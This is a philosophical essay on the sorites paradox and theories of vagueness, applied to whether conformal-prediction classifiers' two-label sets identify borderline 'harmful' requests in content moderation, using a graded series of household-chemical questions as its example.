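The ancient sorites argument, named after the Greek word for "heap", shows why absolute borderline cases are so puzzling. The seven chemical questions are too far apart to state it well, because one could reasonably draw a line between questions 6 and 7. So imagine that someone fills the gaps with slight rewordings until there are 1,000 texts. Text 1 asks where to store bleach, text 1,000 asks for help in injuring someone, and each text is barely more alarming than the one before it. The argument then runs:

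1. Text 1 is safe.
2. For every text in the series, if it is safe, so is the next one.
3. Therefore text 1,000 is safe.

The first premise is obvious. The second, often called the tolerance principle, is that a trivial rewording can't turn a safe request into a harmful one. By this principle, text 2 is safe because text 1 is, text 3 is safe because text 2 is, and 999 such steps lead to the false conclusion that text 1,000 is safe. The argument also works backwards. If text 1,000 is harmful, and a trivial rewording can't make a harmful text safe, then asking where to store bleach is harmful.

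Rejecting the second premise is uncomfortable because it implies that some text in the series is safe while its nearly identical neighbour is harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) also describes a "forced march", in which a speaker has to classify every item in turn. A moderator who does this must either switch from "safe" to "harmful" between two texts that hardly differ or eventually approve text 1,000.

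Theories of vagueness differ in their diagnoses of the argument, and so in their accounts of the texts in the middle. Suppose question 5 is text 500.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists accept that there is a last safe text. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that a statement about a borderline case is true or false, but that we cannot know which. On this view, the second premise is false, and question 5 has a correct label that nobody can discover. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains that the epistemic view puts a sharp division between the red and the non-red, with no real indeterminacy between them, and says that we do not know where the division lies.

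Williamson explains this ignorance by a margin for error. Suppose text 499 is the last safe one and a moderator calls text 500 harmful. The moderator is right, but would have said the same about text 499 and been wrong. A verdict that is right only by luck isn't knowledge, so people can know the status only of texts some distance from the boundary. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson says the relevant errors come from differences in language rather than in the texts. If English speakers had used "harmful" very slightly more strictly, the boundary might have been at text 510. Nobody would have noticed the difference, and the moderator would still have called text 500 "harmful", but the statement would have been false.

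The obvious objection is that nobody put a boundary at text 499. Williamson replies that the boundary depends on how all speakers use the word, in a way as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. The Stanford entry on the sorites objects that this adds another mystery, because the rule that leads from use to boundaries would also have to be unknowable. Williamson also suggests that a statement is false by default if nothing makes it true. This doesn't obviously help with question 5. If nothing makes either "it is harmful" or "it is safe" true, both should be false, which is impossible if "safe" means "not harmful".

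Sorensen is also an epistemicist. According to Beall's review of Sorensen's book *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), Williamson explains only an ignorance that is relative to some kind of mind, such as ours, while Sorensen thinks that no possible mind could find the boundary. Beall criticizes Sorensen for taking classical logic for granted. Nearly everyone agrees that epistemicism is the best response to the sorites if classical logic is beyond question, but the sorites is one of the reasons for questioning it.

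### Supervaluationism and penumbral connections

On the supervaluationist view, question 5 has no hidden correct label, because our use of "harmful" allows the line to be drawn in several places. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, considers all the admissible sharpenings of a vague word, where a sharpening is a way of making the word completely precise. A sharpening is admissible only if it respects the clear cases, so no admissible sharpening makes text 1 harmful. A statement is true if it is true on all admissible sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

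Suppose the admissible sharpenings put the last safe text anywhere from 400 to 600. Then text 300 is safe, text 800 is harmful, and "text 500 is harmful" is true on some sharpenings and false on others. Every sharpening has a last safe text, so the second premise of the sorites is false, even though no particular text is the last safe one on all sharpenings.

Fine's main argument for this view is that borderline statements still have logical relations to one another, which he calls penumbral connections. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both indefinite, but "it is pink and red" is plainly false, because no sharpening makes the blob both. Taking "safe" and "harmful" as opposites, the same method gives sensible results for the chemical questions:

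- "Question 5 is safe or harmful" is true.
- "Question 5 is both safe and harmful" is false.
- "If question 5 is harmful, so is question 6" is true, because every admissible line that puts question 5 on the harmful side puts the more dangerous question 6 there too.

This last connection is a problem for a recent version of epistemicism. In *Vagueness: Two Myths*, Watson (2026) keeps the claim that every borderline statement is true or false but denies that there is a sharp borderline. On this view, the items a vague word applies to are scattered irregularly through the grey zone, as one might expect if meaning follows people's uneven use. But then text 480 could be harmful and the more dangerous text 520 safe. This would violate the principle that a more dangerous request can't be less harmful, which seems at least as secure as the intuition against sharp lines.

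Supervaluationism has its own oddity. It makes "question 5 is safe or harmful" true although neither half is true, and "some text is the last safe one" true although it is true of no particular text. Fine defends this by comparing it to ambiguity. If John has gone fishing at the river, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution, but neither half is true on both meanings. Critics reply that logicians normally settle what an ambiguous sentence means before they call it true, whereas nobody ever makes "harmful" completely precise.

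### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists say that "question 5 is harmful" is true to an intermediate degree, between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). Suppose, for simplicity, that the degree of truth of "this text is safe" falls evenly from 1 at text 1 to 0 at text 1,000. At text 500 it is about 0.5.

Under a common rule, given in *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003), the degree of truth of an "if" statement is 1 minus the amount by which the first part is truer than the second. "If text 500 is safe, so is text 501" then has a degree of 1 − 1/999, or about 0.999. Each step of the sorites is almost completely true, which explains why people accept it, but the 999 small losses add up to 1, the full difference between truth and falsehood.

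Penumbral connections are a serious difficulty for this view. If "question 5 is safe" and "question 5 is harmful" both have degree 0.5, then "it is safe and harmful" should have degree 0, but "it is harmful and harmful" should have degree 0.5. Both conjunctions combine two statements of degree 0.5, so no rule based only on the degrees of the parts can give both results. The table shows three sets of rules.

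| Rules for "and" and "or" | "Safe or harmful" | "Safe and harmful" | "Harmful and harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower degree for "and", higher degree for "or" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz: sum minus 1 (at least 0) for "and", sum (at most 1) for "or" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules modelled on probability | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The degree theorist's best reply is the one in the last row. Mahtani notes that some degree theorists, inspired by probability theory, don't let the degrees of the parts determine the degree of the whole. This preserves the connections but gives up the simple method of calculation that made degrees attractive.

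Another common complaint is that the numbers are absurdly precise. Varzi asks whether it is true to degree 0.6 that someone is bald, or perhaps 0.5999. Dubois, Esteva and colleagues, in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, answer that the numbers only represent an ordering, so they matter only in showing that question 6 is more harmful than question 5. But they concede that it is very hard to build a logic on an ordering alone. The sum of tiny losses above also needs more than an ordering.

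### Contextualism

Everyone accepts that context affects whether a request is harmful, for example when the asker has just made a threat. Contextualists say that the boundary also moves while one person works through the series, even if nothing about the askers changes. Diana Raffman predicted that people who switch category will keep using the new one for as long as they can. A moderator might first say "harmful" at text 560 and then, going back down the series, keep saying it until text 450. According to the Stanford entry on vagueness, Raffman and two psychologists confirmed this pattern in an experiment. The moderator's standard shifts with the switch, so they never treat two neighbouring texts differently by the same standard.

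Delia Graff Fara attributed the boundary's movement to the speaker's interests. When someone looks at two neighbouring texts, their similarity becomes important, so the boundary is never between those two. Each instance of the second premise is true when someone considers it, but the instances are never all true at once.

Jason Stanley objects to contextualism with an example meant to keep the context fixed. In "if that text is safe, then that one is too, and then that one is too", the word "too" forces "safe" to keep one meaning throughout, yet the argument seems just as puzzling. The objection is strong if "safe" works like "here" or "now", whose reference depends directly on the context. On Fara's view it doesn't, because the word can keep the same meaning, roughly "without a significant risk", while the speaker's changing interests alter which risks are significant. Watson is still not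 convinced that contextualism is a full solution, since even a jury of competent speakers in a fixed context would struggle to agree on the last safe text.

### Where the borderline region begins

Adding a middle category doesn't remove the problem of sharp lines. In the supervaluationist example, texts 1 to 400 are safe on every sharpening and text 401 is not, so there is a sharp line between the clearly safe texts and the borderline ones. But a trivial rewording seems unable to make a clearly safe text borderline, just as it seems unable to make a safe text harmful. It is therefore unclear where the borderline region begins, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. A policy with a third label, such as the "controversial" label in Qwen's guard model, has the same problem at both edges of the new category.

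Fine responds that "admissible" is vague too, so there is more than one admissible set of sharpenings, more than one admissible collection of such sets, and so on indefinitely. Degree theorists must say which text is the last one that is safe to degree exactly 1. Williamson considers higher-order vagueness a point in favour of epistemicism, because it follows from the margin for error. On his view, a text is clearly safe if people can know that it is safe. They can know that it is clearly safe only if its neighbour is clearly safe too, so the edge of the clear cases is as hard to locate as the boundary itself.

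Some philosophers, including Wright, deny that the levels of borderline cases continue indefinitely, and point out that nobody talks about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders of indefinite levels reply that people also avoid repeating "know" or "million" several times in a row, even though such repetitions make sense.

Fine has since abandoned supervaluationism for the view that vagueness concerns a range of cases rather than any single case. On this view, someone on the forced march must suspend judgement somewhere, but no particular text requires it. The Stanford entry compares being borderline to being heavy. An object is heavy only relative to a gravitational field, and question 5 would be borderline only relative to a series of other questions. Williamson objects that the logic this view requires rejects too many unobjectionable inferences.

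### Six ways to get a middle category

All these theories concern vague words, but cases can also divide into clear yes, clear no and doubtful without any vagueness. Dubois and colleagues describe six situations that produce this three-way division. The examples in the table apply these situations to requests about chemicals.

| Source of the middle category | Is there a boundary? | Example |
|---|---|---|
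| A property that comes in degrees | No | Requests become gradually more harmful, with no point where harm begins |
| An unknown boundary | Yes, but the rater can't locate it | A new rater hasn't learned where the company draws the line |
| Closeness to a known boundary | Yes | The policy forbids naming exposure times above 10 minutes, and a reply names 11 |
| Conflict between people | Each person has one | Three raters draw the line in different places |
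| Missing information about the item | Yes | The rater doesn't know why the user is asking |
| Too few features to tell items apart | Yes | A nurse and a poisoner type the same words, and the system records only the words |

Disagreement between raters can create a middle category even when no rater is in doubt. Suppose one rater calls every question from 4 upwards harmful, another every question from 5, and a third every question from 6. All three agree that questions 1 to 3 are safe and that 6 and 7 are harmful. One third of the raters call question 4 harmful and two thirds call question 5 harmful, but none of them considers either question borderline.

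Missing information and missing features produce only relative borderline cases, since a fuller record would settle them. A reply that names 11 minutes is close to the line, but its classification is not in doubt. A property that comes in degrees could produce absolute borderline cases, and so could an unknown boundary if, as epistemicists think, our ignorance of it is permanent. Conflict between raters is harder to classify, because some raters may be wrong, but vague words often allow what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls permissible disagreement, in which competent speakers set the threshold differently and none of them is mistaken.

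Several of these sources can be present at once, and Dubois and colleagues attribute part of the controversy over vagueness to people judging a proposal about one source as if it were about another. They particularly emphasize the confusion between degrees of truth and degrees of uncertainty. Suppose a message in an unfamiliar code is equally likely to be a soup recipe or instructions for poisoning someone. Its 50% chance of being harmful is a degree of uncertainty, which decoding the message would remove. The curious tenant's question, by contrast, might be harmful to degree 0.5 even if we knew everything about the tenant.

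## Whether the two-label set marks out the penumbra

A conformal predictor could give both labels to the message in code and to the curious tenant's question, although only the tenant's question is a candidate for the penumbra of "harmful". Anyone who wants to define borderline cases as the texts with two-label sets therefore needs an argument. The most natural one has four premises:

1. Competent raters divide over borderline cases.
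2. Their labels record the division.
3. A good classifier trained on those labels gives borderline cases middling harm scores.
4. Texts with middling harm scores get two-label sets.

Together these claims imply that borderline cases get two-label sets. A definition also requires that only borderline cases get them. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, though several of its parts have defenders and critics.

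### From divided raters to two-label sets

Psychologists have relied on something like the premise about divided raters since at least the 1970s. Dubois and colleagues describe experiments that measure how well a vague word fits an object by the share of people who apply the word to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness gives a reason for doubt. If you believe that a ferry is seaworthy and then learn that it is a borderline case, you should give up your belief, and so should anyone who thought it unseaworthy. By the same reasoning, competent raters who recognise question 5 in the household-chemicals series as borderline do not disagree about it. They would all decline to answer if they could, and their answers differ only because the form makes them choose between "safe" and "harmful". Their answers then depend on how they make that choice. If the instructions tell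 them to mark anything doubtful as harmful, all 20 may do so, giving a borderline case a rater share of 1.

Not everyone agrees that competent speakers must recognise borderline cases. Diana Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that calling a case borderline is always optional. The encyclopedia entry also gives the opposing view that a pupil who uses "noonish" without recognising any borderline cases has not yet mastered "-ish". On either view, raters who must choose a label and have no rule for breaking ties will probably disagree about many borderline cases, which is enough for the argument.

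The premise about labels is false wherever a majority vote leaves one label per text. A company could instead draw labels at random from the raters' votes, or enter question 5 in the calibration set as {safe, harmful}. In *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data*, Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023) extend conformal prediction to examples labelled with sets and prove that the extension is valid. But they treat such a set as imprecise data, in which one of the labels is correct and nobody has recorded which. Epistemicists could accept that description of question 5, but supervaluationists could not, because they hold that neither label is correct.

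Even when the labels record the division, a middling score can have more than one cause. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the question about the word, while no further information would predict the toss. Picking one vote at random from a divided group of raters is like tossing a coin, so a good classifier would give question 5 a score near 0.5. It would also give that score to a text that could be settled by context it lacks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one feature can separate completely when a second is added. A classifier's uncertainty is therefore irreducible only given the features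 it has, and a middling score can belong to a relative borderline case.

The last premise, that middling scores yield two-label sets, holds only for some combinations of α, error rate and nonconformity score. Four thought experiments, none from the literature, show how much the cases that receive two-label sets can differ from the borderline cases.

### A precise word and a weak classifier

Dubois and colleagues use the example of an exam that pupils pass with 10 marks out of 20. Suppose a classifier predicts who passed from attendance records alone, and attendance is unrelated to marks. With a separate cut-off for each label and α = 0.10, about 80% of pupils get the set {passed, failed}. But "passed" has no borderline cases here, since a pupil with 10 marks passed and a pupil with 9 failed, so a case can get both labels without being borderline.

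A defender could answer that these pupils are *relative* borderline cases, doubtful to anyone who has only the attendance records. That seems right, and it may be the best philosophical description of a two-label set, because the item is doubtful relative to a particular classifier, calibration set and α. But checking a register of marks would settle every one of these cases, whereas no such check is supposed to settle the cases in the penumbra of a vague word.

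### A vague word and a perfect classifier

Suppose a classifier perfectly predicts the majority label for the 1,000 texts, of which raters agree on 700 and split 55/45 on the other 300. It gives a harm score of 0.99 when the majority label is "harmful" and 0.01 when it is "safe". If the conformal predictor is calibrated on majority labels, every example has a nonconformity score of 0.01. The cut-off is therefore 0.01 and every text gets only one label, even though "harmful" is as vague as before. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* includes a simulation of a milder case, in which voted labels hide a heavy overlap between the classes.

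Drawing labels from the votes doesn't make this classifier's two-label sets match the disputed texts either. Labels drawn against the majority now have a nonconformity score of 0.99 and raise the cut-off to 0.99, so every text gets both labels, including the question about where to store bleach. The share of two-label sets has gone from none to all, but the sets never separate the 300 disputed texts from the undisputed ones because the classifier gives both groups the same scores.

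### A smaller α

If a company lowered α from 0.10 to 0.01, the band might widen from 0.30–0.62 to 0.06–0.93. Questions 2 to 6 would then all get both labels, including "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" But the penumbra of "harmful" would not have grown, because people would still use the word in the same way.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that conformal prediction fixes the level of confidence first and adjusts the prediction to it, while most methods do the reverse. They also describe two summaries that don't depend on α. A prediction's *credibility* is the highest p-value among the labels, and its *confidence* is 1 minus the second highest. Question 5 had p-values of 0.23 and 0.15, so its credibility is 0.23 and its confidence is 0.85. A defender could drop α and treat a text as more borderline the higher its second p-value is. But the exam pupils would have second p-values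 of 0.25 on average, which would make a typical pupil more borderline than question 5.

Contextualists might object that a word's standards do shift with what is at stake. If "safe" means roughly "without a significant risk", then higher stakes make fewer requests safe and move the boundary towards the bleach question. Lowering α for both classes instead moves the two edges of the band apart, so question 6, the request for stronger fumes, also stops being clearly harmful. Greater caution about harm would hardly make that request less clearly harmful.

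### The series of 1,000 texts

In the series of 1,000 slightly different requests, suppose the harm score never falls from one text to the next, text 301 is the first to reach 0.30, and text 620 is the last at 0.62 or below. Text 300 then gets {safe}, texts 301 to 620 get both labels, and text 621 gets {harmful}. The two-label band therefore has sharp edges, although higher-order vagueness leads us to expect a borderline region with no clear beginning or end.

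This objection is weaker than it looks, since many theories of vagueness have trouble with sharp edges. MacFarlane (2019) argues in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that nonclassical theories are also committed to boundaries that nobody can know. Watson holds that our intuitions support only generic tolerance principles, which allow exceptions, as "people have ten toes" does. The band may satisfy a principle of this kind, since 997 of the 999 neighbouring pairs in the series get the same set.

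But anyone can look up the edges of the band in the system's settings, while the boundaries that MacFarlane discusses are unknowable. A defender might try to blur the edges by considering all the calibration sets that the company could have drawn, but this blur shrinks as the calibration set grows, and collecting more examples surely doesn't make the penumbra of "harmful" any sharper. The share of harmful texts below *t*<sub>h</sub> would typically vary between about 8% and 12%, so text 301 would be inside the band for some calibration sets and outside it for others. With 20,000 harmful examples, the typical variation is only about 0.2 percentage points.

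### Epistemicism and the one correct label

Epistemicism is the theory of vagueness that best fits the coverage guarantee. Split conformal prediction assumes that every item has one correct label, as Daheim and Gurevych point out, and epistemicists accept this even for text 500.

The conformal guarantee concerns the label that raters would give. *The End of Vagueness* (Kerr and Scharp, 2022) quotes Williamson's warning that truth-conditions "cannot be reduced to the statistics of assent and dissent". In particular, Williamson denies that a statement is true exactly when a majority assents to it. A set that reliably contains the majority label may therefore leave out the true one.

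On Williamson's view, nobody can know the true labels of borderline texts, so a company cannot use those labels for calibration. It could leave the borderline texts out of the calibration set, but then the coverage guarantee would not apply to them. If they make up 20% of its traffic, 90% coverage on the other 80% guarantees only 72% coverage overall.

Williamson also ties borderline cases to the limits of a speech community. He allows that a being with far greater powers than ours might know whether a borderline thin person is thin, but adds that the abilities of creatures outside the speech community are irrelevant. Text 500 is borderline because English speakers can't know whether it is harmful. The width of a conformal band depends instead on how well one model separates safe texts from harmful ones, so two companies whose customers speak the same English can have quite different bands.

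### Could AI find the boundary?

Kerr and Scharp think that AI could overcome some of the ignorance that epistemicists consider permanent. They attribute to Williamson four reasons why the boundary is unknowable, and they answer each. If they are right, a classifier's band might shrink towards the hidden boundary as the classifier improved, and its width would measure how much ignorance was left.

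| Williamson's reason | Kerr and Scharp's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can survey everyone's use of a word | Technology companies now record a vast amount of it |
| Slightly different use would have moved the boundary | Meaning depends on broad patterns of use, which small differences leave intact |
| Nobody knows how use determines meaning | Linguists' theories of meaning already describe this |
| People's use of a word includes mistakes | Mistakes about particular objects don't affect the judgements that fix meaning, such as which sentences follow from which |

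Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve, and the app uses data about how people use colour words to answer that it is lavender. In a more realistic example, experts know a plant's genetics and biochemistry, but nobody has classified it. Facts about how people use "orchid" make it an orchid, but nobody has put those facts together. An algorithm trained on experts' classifications then identifies it, and "orchid" becomes a little less vague. Kerr and Scharp call the resulting view technological epistemicism, according to which vagueness is ignorance, but better technology can reduce it. They add that people won't accept such verdicts unless the AI can explain them.

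The orchid example may not apply to "harmful". Botanists can appeal to a scientific classification, and Kerr and Scharp say that an expert who denied that the plant was an orchid would be mistaken. But it is hard to say what mistake a rater on either side of question 5 has made.

Kerr and Scharp's answers are also in tension with their conclusion. Suppose that judgements about what follows from what mostly determine meaning. One such judgement is "if question 5 is harmful, so is question 6", which is true whether the boundary is at text 400, 500 or 600. Narrowing the evidence to these judgements makes meaning more stable, but it also leaves less evidence to pick out one boundary. Kerr and Scharp count patterns of classification as evidence too, but those patterns are mixed for exactly the texts in dispute. A classifier trained on them could still switch from "safe" to "harmful" at text 507,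 but the switch would depend on its training data and on the developers' cut-off.

Kerr and Scharp do not expect all vagueness to disappear. They find it most plausible that there are several kinds. In some cases, a thing is red but nobody has yet worked that out from our use of the word. In others, our use leaves the question open, and in still others the world itself may be indeterminate. If our use of "harmful" leaves question 5 open, no amount of data about use will settle it.

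### Several readings of one policy

Supervaluationists would say that question 5 is borderline because the admissible sharpenings of "harmful" disagree about it. A set of verdicts looks like a natural way to record this disagreement. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (Caprio, 2025) shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, one can construct a conformal set by first deriving a set of probability distributions from the data and then deriving the prediction set from those distributions. The distributions play a role similar to that of the sharpenings, but they are forecasts of the next observation, whereas a sharpening is a way of using a word. The construction would produce a set of distributions even if the label were a precise word such as "passed".

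A company could include the sharpenings directly by labelling its calibration texts once for each admissible reading of its policy. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, provide the theorem this needs, although they had hospitals and demographic groups in mind. They compute a conformal set for each data source and output the union, which contains every label that appears in at least one set. The union contains the correct label at least 1 − α of the time for every source and for any mixture of sources.

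Suppose three readings of a ban on "detailed" instructions put the first harmful question at 4, 5 and 6. The cut-offs in the table are invented.

| Reading | *t*<sub>h</sub> | *t*<sub>s</sub> | Question 3 (0.30) | Question 4 (0.49) | Question 5 (0.51) | Question 6 (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.47 | 0.35 | {safe} | {harmful} | {harmful} | {harmful} |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | {safe} | {safe} | {harmful} | {harmful} |
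| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.55 | {safe} | {safe} | {safe} | {harmful} |
| Union | 0.47 | 0.55 | {safe} | {safe, harmful} | {safe, harmful} | {harmful} |

No single reading produces a two-label set for any of these questions, but the readings disagree on questions 4 and 5, so the union of their sets contains both labels for those two. This is the closest that two-label sets come to a supervaluationist penumbra, and here the second label does not result from the classifier's weakness.

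Pooling all the labels in one calibration set would not have the same effect. As Yang and Jin note, pooled calibration is valid only for the mixture of sources in the pool, so coverage for one of the readings could be well below 90%.

However, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than a supervaluationist would want. Whichever reading the company has in mind, the set contains that reading's label at least 90% of the time, but it may contain all the readings' labels less often. With *K* readings, the set can miss each reading's label on a different 10% of texts, so the guarantee for all of them together is only 1 − *K*α, or 70% for three readings.

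The figure is better if the readings run from strict to lenient, so that anything harmful on one reading is harmful on every stricter one. The set {safe} then misses a label only if the case is harmful on the strictest reading, and {harmful} misses one only if the case is safe on the most lenient. Every failure is therefore a failure for one of these two readings, so the set contains every reading's label at least 1 − 2α of the time, or 80% when α = 0.1, however many readings there are.

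A system with 90% coverage of all the labels at once could still miss the whole penumbra. If the readings disagree on only 5% of texts, the system can give each of those a single label and still meet the 90% target by succeeding on the other 95%. To rule this out, the company has to calibrate on disputed texts alone. For each disputed text, it takes the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is the cut-off needed to include both labels. With 199 such texts and α = 0.10, it uses the 180th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, every text with a harm score from 0.15 to 0.85 gets both labels. At least 90% of new disputed texts will then get both labels, provided they are exchangeable with the old ones.

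This does guarantee something about borderline cases, but only in one direction. The band from 0.15 to 0.85 also includes question 6, which is harmful on all three readings. To limit such errors too, the company could make "disputed" a third label with its own cut-off. Some texts would then get sets such as {safe, disputed}, because the classifier can't tell which side of the penumbra's edge they fall on. Somebody would still have to decide which readings of the policy are admissible, and Fine admits that this is vague too.

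### Graded prediction sets

A degree theorist might object that a label is either in a conformal set or out of it, while "harmful" applies to question 5 to some degree. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2026) replaces the choice between in and out with a degree of exclusion for each label, from 0 (fully included) to 1 (fully excluded). The guarantee is then that the correct label's average degree of exclusion is at most α. An ordinary conformal set is the special case in which every degree is 0 or 1.

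Dividing the degrees by α turns them into *e-values*, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. The correct label's e-value is at most 1 on average, so a high e-value is evidence against a label. An e-value of 5 excludes the label at a level of 1/5, or 0.20. For question 5, "safe" might have an e-value of 5 and "harmful" one of 3, while for the bleach question "harmful" might have an e-value of 50. An ordinary set with α = 0.05 would show only whether each e-value reached 20, so it would exclude "harmful" for the bleach question and neither label for question 5.

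These numbers behave differently from degrees of truth. In the exam example, the attendance records provide no evidence against either label, so a graded set could have a degree of exclusion near 0 for both "passed" and "failed". If we read low exclusion as high truth, it would be almost completely true both that the pupil passed and that the pupil failed. The numbers also change when the classifier improves, although the pupil's result stays the same. Finally, the guarantee refers to one correct label, but degree theorists deny that question 5 has one.

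Graded sets come closer to degrees of truth when they combine several readings of a policy. Koning and van Meer note that averaging ordinary prediction sets generally produces a graded one. Averaging the three sets for question 4 in the table gives "safe" a degree of exclusion of 1/3, because only the strict reading excludes it, and "harmful" a degree of 2/3. The two figures are reversed for question 5, so "harmful" applies a little more to question 5 than to question 4, as a degree theorist would expect. The averages are a reasonable summary of how the readings disagree, but they have no coverage guarantee. Averaging preserves the guarantee only if all the sets are meant to contain the same correct label, and here each reading has its own.

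### A match of function

A defender can give up the claim about meaning and argue instead that two-label sets do what borderline cases require. In Hart's penumbra, the rule doesn't determine an answer, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Escalating a case gives someone that responsibility. Hart was writing about courts, and the application to moderation is new, but it fits his text well.

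Hart criticized judges who don't notice, or pretend not to notice, that they are in the penumbra. Such a judge might take a few features of a car, such as running on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, and treat them as the test for a "vehicle" in every context. The judge would then ban an electric toy car from the park and allow a bicycle, whatever the purpose of the rule. Hart says we might as well toss a penny. A chatbot that answers question 4 because it scores 0.49 and refuses question 5 because it scores 0.51 applies its policy in much the same way. A reviewer can instead ask what the policy is for.

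This reply resolves some earlier objections. Any rule for referring cases to a reviewer needs sharp cutoffs, and it is sensible to refer more cases when mistakes become more serious. Neither fact has to reflect anything about the meaning of "harmful".

If the school sent every pupil with a two-label set to an official, the official would only look up the marks and would have nothing to decide. The opposite failure is worse from Hart's point of view, because when a classifier gives a disputed comment a score of 0.96, the system removes it automatically and nobody takes responsibility for the choice. How well two-label sets perform Hart's function therefore depends on whether the classifier's middling scores coincide with real disputes. In Yadav's tests, they coincided fairly often for the specialist toxicity models and hardly at all for the commercial general model.

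The function also requires a reviewer who, like Hart's judge, has the authority to choose and does so in light of social aims. A paid rater who tries to guess the majority label has no such authority, and neither does a stronger model trained on the same labels. If a reviewer with authority rules that questions about exposure times are harmful, the ruling changes the correct label for similar texts. The company then has to relabel those texts in its calibration set, or the coverage guarantee will still apply to the old policy.

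Not every penumbral case needs its own decision. Hart mentions that courts sometimes read the words of a criminal statute in the sense an ordinary person would think of first, because they consider this fairer. A company could similarly decide that its chatbot will answer doubtful questions about household safety. Someone with authority would then have settled these cases in advance, so sending each one to a reviewer would add little.

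A company could measure how well the two-label set marks out Hart's penumbra. For each two-label text, reviewers would record whether further information settled the label or whether they had to make a choice that the policy left open. They would do the same for a random sample of texts with single-label sets. The company could then count how many escalated cases needed a decision in Hart's sense, and estimate from the random sample how many such cases the system had decided by itself.
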